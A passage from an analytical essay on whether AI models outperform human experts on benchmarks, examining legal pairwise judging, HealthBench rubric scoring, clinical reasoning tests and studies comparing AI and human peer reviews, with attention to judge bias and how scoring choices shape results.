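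A model can have a low pass rate even when most of its work is right. The tasks average about 11 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently with probability 0.916, it would meet all 11 in 0.916¹¹, or about 38%, of attempts. So a model that misses one criterion in twelve could get the top score on this benchmark. The criteria in a real task aren't independent, but the calculation shows how far the pass rate can fall below the share of criteria met.

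A professional who missed one criterion in twelve would also fail most of the tasks. Garre and colleagues report no scores for people, so we can't tell from the best model's 38.3% whether it is better or worse than the experts. Garre and colleagues also report no check of the AI judge against human graders. Each task's author started from work in which models had already failed, which makes the set harder for models than ordinary office work, but not necessarily harder for people.

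Even with human scores, the benchmark could not fully measure a model that was better than the people who wrote the criteria. In more than half the tasks, an answer must contain every item on the author's list and nothing else. If the author had overlooked a ninth housebound code, a model that found it could fail for including it.

### Comparing pairs and scoring with rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the law professors study, tested whether lawyers judge better by comparing answers or by scoring them on a rubric. The researchers had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising attorneys, some at major US firms, then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices. Because the researchers had set the quality levels, they could check both methods against an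 order that didn't depend on the attorneys' opinions.

The pairwise choices matched the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). With three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation on a task to 0.5, so the attorneys' combined choices must have been right or nearly right on most tasks.

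Individual choices were much less reliable, matching the intended order 66.9% of the time. The combined result is more reliable because errors partly cancel out. The 1,530 choices work out to 51 per task, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were evenly divided. If the attorneys' errors are independent, a majority of 17 choices is right about 93% of the time.

Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. This is almost exactly the value given by a standard formula for the reliability of an average, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of graders (17) and r is the reliability of a single grader (0.58). But reliability only means that another group of similar professors would give similar grades,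 including any mistakes they all share.

Nagl nevertheless prefers rubrics for exams, because a student can see which criterion an answer failed and challenge the decision. A pairwise choice gives no reasons and doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. AI judges also agree more closely with human graders when they use rubrics written for the particular task. *JudgmentBench* therefore supports pairwise comparison mainly for ranking answers.

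The benchmark can't show whether attorneys can recognise work better than their own. The researchers deliberately made some answers worse than others, and it is easier to notice that a weak answer is missing something than to tell which of two excellent answers is better. The results also don't show whether the best of the three levels is above or below what the attorneys could have written. The intended order may be wrong in places, since a model asked for a mediocre answer can produce a good one. To test attorneys on work above their own level, researchers would need pairs of excellent answers and a way to determine which is better without relying on attorneys.

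## Medical answers scored on rubrics that physicians wrote

Comparisons between models and physicians often rely on rubrics, even though the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* ranked answers more reliably by comparing pairs. OpenAI published a rubric-based test, HealthBench, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some synthetic and others written by people trying to make a model fail. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an AI judge checks that reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. There are 48,562 criteria in all.

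### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, the score for one conversation is

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of all positive wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the value of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Meeting a negative criterion, such as giving dangerous advice, costs points. The final score is the average over all conversations, multiplied by 100.

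A hypothetical rubric for replies to a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 5 points for each of three useful explanations. A reply with all three explanations but no mention of an ambulance scores 15/25, or 60%. A reply with only "call an ambulance now" scores 40%. Most physicians would rather the patient received the second reply, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

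OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians'. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, which averages F1 over the "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this supports using the model in place of a human grader but doesn't show that it grades better than one.

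*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, with usually two physicians judging the same reply on the same criterion. They marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If they had given verdicts at random at that same rate, they would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

Unusually strict or lenient physicians caused few of the disagreements. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty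 made no difference. OpenAI could reduce some of the disagreement by writing clearer, more complete cases, but most of it would remain.

### When physicians could no longer improve the replies

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's reply. The Decoder reports that with models from September 2024, the edited replies scored highest and the physicians' unaided replies scored lowest. With GPT-4.1 and o3, the April 2025 models, the physicians' edits no longer raised the score.

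The 2024 result serves as a control. It shows that the rubrics could register physicians' improvements when there was enough to improve, so the later failure isn't simply due to rubrics that miss everything physicians contribute. On average, physicians who edited the newer replies did not add more points than they removed.

The score might not rise even if the physicians improved the replies. A physician might correct a mistake that no criterion covers, or cut a long passage that happened to earn points. If an edit adds one 5-point item and deletes another, the score stays the same regardless of how much the edit would help the patient. OpenAI could test whether the edits improved the replies by having other physicians compare the edited and unedited versions blind.

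Such a panel would still miss any mistake that physicians generally don't recognise. The editors would leave it in, and the rubric wouldn't penalise it, because the physicians who wrote the rubric had the same training as the editors. The average is also a poor measure of the top expert. If one editor in twenty could improve nearly every reply and the others made theirs slightly worse, the average would show no improvement.

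OpenAI also acknowledges that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chat. Some of the models' lead over unaided physicians may therefore come from practice with the format.

### Harder tasks and stronger physicians

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations with clinicians about consultations, documentation and research. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced on the index site Wizwand, OpenAI chose the 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. It made tasks that were difficult for its recent models about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to expose a model's weaknesses.

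OpenAI also collected replies from physicians in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who replied | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
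| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of ChatGPT with added features, including medical literature search. It scored 11 points higher than plain GPT-5.4, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

The selection of tasks favours the physicians. Suppose that 10% of the candidate tasks are hard for a model, which scores 30 on them and 70 on the rest, for an average of 66. Physicians average 66 on both groups. If the hard tasks make up 35% of the benchmark, the model's average falls to 56 while the physicians' stays at 66. The physicians now appear ten points better only because the benchmark has a larger share of hard tasks. The adversarial tasks have a similar effect, since nobody wrote tasks to exploit the weaknesses of physicians.

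This selection probably lowered the scores of OpenAI's models more than those of their competitors. It may also exaggerate the progress of later OpenAI models. Some tasks will have entered the benchmark because an earlier model happened to do worse than usual on them, and a new model of the same ability would do better.

Other choices favour the models. The judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the systems under test. Checking one criterion at a time leaves a judge less room for favouritism than picking an overall winner, but some room remains in borderline cases. OpenAI's models have also probably had far more physician feedback on their replies than the specialists who wrote replies for the study. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and that their feedback informs both the company's rubrics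 and how ChatGPT responds.

Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000),

where s is the original score between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the length of the reply in characters. Each extra 1,000 characters therefore costs about 2.9 points out of 100. A reply of 3,100 characters, the average for the later model GPT-5.6 Sol, loses 3.2 points. A reply shorter than 2,000 characters gains points, but never more than 5.9.

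If OpenAI doubled the length penalty, a model that averages 3,100 characters would lose another 3.2 points and the physicians would gain at most another 5.9. Together these changes could erase GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points, but not the 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, assuming its replies are about that long. The smaller lead is also less certain statistically. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, an average over 525 tasks has a margin of error of about three points.

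The choice of tasks and the conditions for the physicians make the larger lead more impressive, but the format and the physicians' feedback make it less so. Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't tell whether they cancel out.

### Points that no author thought of

A model can outscore physicians on a rubric that physicians wrote because it is easier to list what a good reply should contain than to write one that contains all of it. Several physicians can also list more together than any one of them would remember.

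Suppose three physicians write a rubric, and each independently thinks of 60% of the points that matter. Together they would list 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, of those points. Any one of them answering alone would cover 0.60/0.936, or 64%, of the list. A model that thinks of 80% of the points that matter would cover about 80% of the list and so outscore every author. Its superiority would be real but limited to giving a more complete reply than any single author, by the authors' own standards.

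The rubric can't measure anything beyond those standards. In this example, 6.4% of the points that matter are missing from the list. A model that covers everything on the list scores 100%, and so does a better model that also includes the missing points. After the length adjustment, the better model scores slightly lower. It loses 0.6 points if its extra insight takes 200 characters, and more if the insight contradicts one of the criteria. Its superiority would stay hidden even in harder conversations, as long as people with the same knowledge write the rubrics.

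A broadly worded criterion such as "gives appropriate advice for this patient" could credit an idea that its author never had, but only if the judge recognises the idea as good. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with evaluative wording like this.

Rubrics can also make a model seem better than physicians when it isn't. A wrong statement lowers the score only through the length it adds, unless a rubric writer anticipated the error and wrote a criterion that penalizes it. A model that reliably covers the expected points but adds an unexpected error can therefore outscore a physician who covers fewer points and makes no error.

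*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why some of its criteria matter more than others or link them to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the criteria easier to check and defend. But experts also write the guidelines, so a model that is ahead of the guidelines would still lose points.

### Newer models on the same rubrics

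Scores have risen since April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026), by the InclusionMed Collaboration, which is independent of OpenAI, ran HealthBench Professional on newer models, again with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It reports scores for each of five clinical workflows, such as diagnosis or treatment planning. Each task belongs to one workflow, so a model's overall score can't be lower than its score on its worst workflow.

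| Model | Worst workflow | Clinical decision-making | Patient communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.4 | 63.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 62.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 52.8 | 64.4 |

All five models therefore scored at least ten points above the physicians' 43.7 overall, even without the additions in ChatGPT for Clinicians. The models come from three companies, so their lead can't be due only to any bias GPT-5.4 has toward its own family. However, the benchmark has been public since April, so newer models may have been trained on its tasks or rubrics. The human score still comes from OpenAI's original group of physicians.

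*InclusionMed* left out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well. Eight models' scores on it had a standard deviation of at most 4 points, while the same models' averages on the collaboration's other tasks for healthcare professionals ranged from 24.1 to 55.6. Fewer than three of the eight reached 85 on HealthBench, so the narrow spread wasn't due to all of them nearing full marks. A test that barely distinguishes a weak model from a strong one can't show how far the strong one is ahead of physicians.

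### Physicians as judges

In June 2026 OpenAI reported a comparison that relied on physicians' ratings rather than a count of rubric points. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies by physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and help with health decisions. It also found fewer failures in the model's replies, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for necessary context.

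This design avoids two problems with HealthBench Professional. The conversations were meant to be representative rather than difficult for models, and reviewers could give credit for a good point that no rubric author had foreseen. But the text of OpenAI's announcement leaves out the size of the lead, the number of reviewers and how often they agreed. It also leaves out whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model, and whether the physicians who wrote replies were specialists in the subject. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the law professors' comparison, where readers can check the margin, agreement and blinding.

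A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* had asked for blinded physicians in a related case, a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues in which general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on tests that included HealthBench. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the reviewer called the use of HealthBench circular because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge (GPT-4.1) and one of the best-performing models (GPT-5). A company's models may do well on its benchmark because both reflect the same ideas about what makes a good reply.

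Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different companies. They also collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an AI model during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated replies from six AI systems without knowing which system had written them, and each reply received three ratings. The three general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a 1-to-4 scale, and the other three systems averaged between 3.17 and 3.27.

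The physicians agreed only weakly on individual replies (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). But all twelve ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, so the overall ranking is more reliable than the individual ratings. The reviewer still considered the new model panel partly circular and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence.

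The added test addresses the objection about OpenAI's influence fairly well, but it can't show that models surpass physicians, because no physician wrote any of the replies. The best system also scored within 0.4 points of the maximum, so the scale left little room for a higher score. Repeating the test with specialists' replies mixed in would directly check OpenAI's claim.

### Tests of clinical reasoning

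The newsletter AI-Rx argues that OpenAI's panel probably measured how well the model communicates, not how well it reasons. Scores on HealthBench Professional give this some support, since the ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* all did better on patient communication (median 69.1) than on clinical decision-making (median 55.5). But the five models in the table also have decision-making scores well above the physicians' overall score of 43.7. We would need the physicians' scores for each type of task to know where the models' lead is largest.

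AI-Rx relies mainly on *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed the information in stages. The models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), often failing more than 80% of these questions. They did best at naming the final diagnosis once they had more information. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

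The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because one mistake was enough to fail a question, as in *GDP.xlsx*. A reply had to include every right option and no wrong one, so a model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would fail about 80% of the questions. Physicians might fail many of them too, but the study didn't test any. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are now well out of date.

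The study is good evidence that those models were unreliable at listing possible diagnoses, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that physicians scored lower on a different task. It does show why a high rubric score shouldn't be taken as evidence of sound reasoning. If a rubric allows partial credit, a reply can score well even when it leaves out the correct diagnosis.

*InclusionMed* includes a stricter test, based on 312 difficult cases published by Massachusetts General Hospital. A model must name the main diagnosis given in the published report without adding any diagnosis that the case doesn't support. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.7 across this test and HealthBench Professional. Since it scored at least 61.4 on HealthBench Professional, it got at most about 56% of the hospital cases fully right. This test also has no score for physicians, but a model could earn credit for a diagnosis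 that most physicians would have missed. The same would be true if researchers judged a model's advice by what later happened to patients.

### When the reference answers are uncertain

Disagreement among physicians also makes it harder to tell experts from non-experts, as the study of chest X-rays showed. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a disease. A coin toss will always match one of them. If the reference standard in such cases is just one doctor's view, another doctor can do no better than a coin toss, however skilled she is.

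In the X-ray data, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 for detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) across all 500 images, and three independent radiologists averaged 0.68. But on the 162 images where all five reference radiologists agreed, the model scored 0.35 and the independent radiologists 0.70. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart. Accuracy on the same images was 0.91 for the model and 0.98 for the radiologists.

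The same effect could be large in HealthBench. Two physicians who guess still agree half the time, so a split rate of 22.5% could mean that as many as 45% of the verdicts were guesses. In that extreme case, a true difference of ten points between two sets of replies would show up as only 5.5 points. A small gap, such as the one between the physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro on HealthBench Professional, is therefore poor evidence that the two are equally good.

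But random disagreement only shrinks differences, so it can't explain why the newest models score so far above the physicians. Either the models' replies are better by the standards of the physicians who wrote the rubrics, or the models have learned which points those physicians tend to reward. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having physicians with no connection to OpenAI write new rubrics for unpublished cases, and then scoring new replies from both specialists and models.

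## Peer reviews judged as a whole and claim by claim

A judge who checks an answer one claim at a time can credit a good point that a rubric would miss because nobody listed it in advance, as long as the judge recognises it as correct. Peer review, in which researchers criticise a paper before a journal publishes it, suits this kind of check because a review consists of separate criticisms that the judge can compare with the paper. In 2026, one study compared whole reviews by a model and by people, and another had scientists rate the criticisms individually. Both produced results that put a model ahead of good human reviewers, but their results differ on who makes more mistakes.

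### Whole reviews by Claude and by paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses 134 human reviews of 124 drafts, collected between 2019 and 2026 from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high in quality, and former journal editors called the reviews among the best they had seen. The reviewers were therefore well above average, though nobody checked whether they were the best available for each draft. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, and he told Times Higher Education that he had expected the study to justify human reviewing, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result.

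Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised draft and rapidPeer's reviewer instructions, and had no tools. This compares the model with people doing nearly the same job, although the people could also consult supplementary files. In the tuned condition, which tests what the model can do with more help, it received a prompt written specifically for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging and left out the judging criteria, so they did not tailor it to the judge's preferences.

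*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the AI judge, GPT-5.5, compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. A judge choosing at random would give each side about a quarter of the pairs and leave about half undecided. When GPT-5.5 was given only the reviews, it preferred Claude's in every decided pair. When the researchers also gave it the drafts, Claude still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs and the human reviewers won none.

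Three former journal editors then compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%, according to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 70% to 95%. They were not independent, because three editors read the same ten pairs. The uncertainty depends on how the four votes for human reviews fell:

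| Votes for the human review | Pairs the AI won by majority | 95% range for its true win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote in each of four pairs | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Two in one pair, one in each of two others | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Two in each of two pairs | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

The editors' votes are therefore good evidence that the AI reviews were at least competitive, but only weak evidence of how far ahead they were. The ranges also don't account for any differences between these three editors and others.

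The AI judge, GPT-5.5, preferred Claude's review in all 134 pairs, so Claude's true win rate with this judge is very probably above 97%. This shows only that Claude's reviews had more of something that led GPT-5.5 to prefer them, which could be better criticism or a trait such as length, tidiness or tone.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports that readers of the study's appendix objected that nearly all the drafts were quantitative, that a model devised the areas in which the reviews were compared, and that the editors were probably not specialists in the drafts' subjects. The second objection matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made separately. The third is more serious because an editor from another field can tell whether a review is thorough and constructive but may not notice a plausible-sounding mistake about the method.

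### Who counted the mistakes

King and Worthington therefore also checked the reviews' claims against the drafts. They report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This may be their most important result, because it doesn't depend on which review a judge likes better.

Much depends on who or what did the checking, which they do not say where they introduce the check. It was probably a model, because their introduction attributes the study's judgements to "other AI models" and the former editors, and the editors judged only ten pairs.

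A model checker could produce the same result even if both kinds of review were equally accurate. Suppose nine in every hundred claims are wrong in each kind. The checker catches 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes but only 30% of Claude's, because it tends to misread the same passages as Claude. It then counts 8.1 mistakes per hundred claims for the human reviewers and 2.7 for Claude, a third as many. A checker that also wrongly rejected specialists' less familiar points would widen the gap.

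The chance that two models make the same mistake depends on the claim. A model can easily check whether a draft reports a sample size, and an interview in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* describes AI reviewers as strongest on checkable inconsistencies of this kind. Whether the sample is large enough for the field is harder to check, and two models are more likely to make the same mistake about it.

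### Criticisms rated one by one

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in a subfield they knew. Some criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and search the web except for the publishers' sites.

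The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. For each paper, the scientist also picked the best and worst of up to three human reviewers.

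The third column below is the fully positive rate divided by the share of correct criticisms, so it is approximate. The last column counts ties in the model's favour.

| Reviewer | Correct | Highly significant and well supported, if correct | Fully positive | Whole review at least as good as the top-rated human's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 52% | 48.2% | |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 46% | 36.2% | |
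| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 70% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 63% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 61% | 50.2% | 30.3% |

Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 86.2% were correct, compared with 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's. But about 70% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were also important and well supported, compared with about 52% of the human's. Overall, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms and 48.2% of the human's were correct, important and well supported. So a judge will prefer the human if they count errors, but GPT-5.2 if they look for important, well-supported points.

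The scientists judged GPT-5.2 less favourably on whole reviews, where it matched or beat the top-rated human on slightly under half the papers. One likely reason is that the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Over the 109 sets of ratings, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings for their criticisms, or about five per review, and GPT-5.2 received 259, or fewer than two and a half per review.

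The limit of five criticisms may have raised the models' fully positive rate, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. A model limited to five can choose the most important ones, whereas human reviewers also list typos and small omissions. The 60.0% therefore shows that GPT-5.2 wasted less of the authors' time per criticism, but not that it found more of a paper's flaws.

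Unlike the Harvard editors, the scientists knew which reviews came from models, and this could have biased them either way. The journals had also published the human reviews, so the models may have learned some of them in training even though they could not look them up. On the other hand, choosing the best of up to three reviewers after reading all their reviews gives the human side an advantage, though the best of three is still far below the top expert in a field.

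### Where the models went wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' written comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle-physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The specialist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because teams at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keep such material internal.

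Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37, a model had wrongly written that something was missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.

The air-pollution criticism was plainly wrong, because whether the paper contains the correction is a matter of fact. The physics criticism was wrong only if the field's custom is a good one. Nearly every specialist who follows a custom would mark a model down for questioning it, even if the model was right, so these 54 comments could hide some cases where the model was superior. Presumably most of them describe real misjudgements, since specialists often have practical reasons for their customs.

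The list covers only comments about AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers make the same mistakes. Another 132 comments praised the models, most often for statistical rigour (45) and for reading the submitted code (28). One specialist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had used the code to find an ambiguity in a paper's central equation, and said they rarely did this themselves because it takes so long.

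### Why the error counts disagree

In the *Nature* study, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with 7.7% for the top-rated human and 20.9% for the lowest-rated human. In the Harvard study, the AI's error rate was a third of that of human reviewers whom editors had praised highly. Differences between the human reviewers don't easily explain why the AI did better relative to humans in the Harvard study, because the Harvard reviewers should have been closer to the top-rated group.

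The two studies used different models and papers, and they counted different things. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model the scientists rated. A typical *Nature*-family paper in the sample had two supplementary files and 18 code files, and some had hundreds. Kim and colleagues attribute many of the false "missing" claims to models losing track of such material. In the matched condition, Claude had only one draft to read. A criticism that was merely unclear failed the scientists' test for correctness, whereas King and Worthington counted incorrect claims.

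The checker probably matters at least as much. In PeerReview Bench, a benchmark built by Kim and colleagues, a model replaces the scientists and applies the same three criteria. The table compares the fully positive rates each kind of checker gave.

| Reviewer | Scientists | AI checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |
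| GPT-5.4 | not rated | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not rated | 71.5% |

Replacing the specialists with an AI checker raised GPT-5.2's rate by 29 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 22. With the same AI checker, moving to a newer model raised OpenAI's rate by five points and lowered Anthropic's by four. The benchmark uses 78 papers and the scientists rated 82, but that difference can hardly explain a 29-point gap. This is indirect evidence about errors, because the rate also includes significance and evidence, but it shows that an AI checker can rate AI reviews far more favorably than specialists do.

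Specialists' judgments are not fully reliable either. Two specialists rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct in 85.8% of cases, but κ was only 0.28. These figures imply that each specialist marked about 11% of the criticisms as incorrect, and that the other agreed with those markings only a little over a third of the time. The six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

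We can't say how much of the conflict comes from the models, the papers or the checkers. To find out, specialists would have to check Claude Opus 4.8's reviews and human reviews of the same papers without knowing who wrote which. Two other comparisons that King and Worthington cite don't settle the question. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

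### Judges that share a taste or a mistake

Researchers use AI judges, such as the one that compared office work on GDPval, because specialists' time is expensive. One known danger is that models can prefer text written by other models. King and Worthington, who cite research by Laurito and colleagues (2025) on this bias, tested for it by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner reports that Claude's reviews kept their advantage in this test and among reviews of similar length. The study of law professors had no such test.

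The rewriting makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was responding only to wording, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the kinds of criticism that models tend to make. If GPT-5.5 would have asked for another robustness test, it may give a higher rating to a review that asks for one, whatever the review's style.

King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it would share no lineage with the reviewer, but models from different companies can still have learned the same mistakes from similar texts. Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. They counted two criticisms as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers from different companies, 20.9% were similar, compared with 3.4% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

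There were 65,704 pairs to compare, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 do it. They first tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones (its specificity). They then corrected its counts with

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction implies that GPT-5.4 classified about 6% of the human pairs as similar, and that roughly half of those were false matches. Without the labelled sample, human reviewers would have looked nearly twice as repetitive as they were. The correction still assumes that GPT-5.4 has the same error rates on human and AI reviews.

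The sixfold difference overstates how similar the AI reviews are, because they were shorter, and two short lists of major problems are more likely to match item for item. The average AI review contained 4.2 criticisms, so each criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another model's review (4.2 × 0.209). The average human review contained 8.8, so each criticism had about 0.3 matches in another person's review. By this measure, the AI reviews overlapped about three times as much as the human reviews.

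Similar criticisms can be right, since competent reviewers should notice the same serious flaws. But the overlap means a second model's approval adds less than a second specialist's would. It also weakens the case for panels of models. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the things a human reviewer criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms.

An AI checker can agree with specialists often and still catch no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the specialists on correctness in 87.9% of cases, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But each specialist approved about 89% of the criticisms, so a checker that approved every one would have agreed with them about 89% of the time. Agreement on the criticisms that specialists rejected would be a better test.

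### Criticisms that no human reviewer made

About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26.0%) resembled nothing in the human reviews, so scoring the models by their overlap with those reviews would have given them no credit for these criticisms. The scientists judged 81.8% of them correct, nearly the same share as for the other AI criticisms, though fewer were highly significant. The main strength of checking claim by claim is that it let specialists confirm real problems that the models had found and up to three reviewers had missed.

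PeerReview Bench partly gives up this strength. It defines precision as the share of a model's criticisms that the AI checker rates fully positive, and recall as the share of good human criticisms that the model repeats. Its main score combines the two. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 50.9 out of 100 with a recall of 38.4%, which Kim and colleagues describe as far below the human ceiling. But no human reviewer would reach that ceiling either, since one reviewer's criticisms covered only 25.8% of another's, although that figure includes minor points, which are harder to match.

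Researchers can also test reviewers without relying on a judge's opinion, by planting errors in a paper and counting how many each reviewer finds. GeekWeek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes such a test by a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 models papers from a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers had read clinical trial reports containing deliberate flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the flaws and the weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers had found 27%.

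The computer scientist Nihar Shah has pointed out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because they weren't asked to list every error and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may stop reading. This objection wouldn't apply to the rapidPeer reviewers, who were asked to be comprehensive. The test is good evidence that current models find known kinds of error more thoroughly than the human reviewers in it did. It doesn't show how often models report flaws that aren't there, and it can't include errors that no expert would recognise, because nobody could plant them.

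### Better papers and unusual ones

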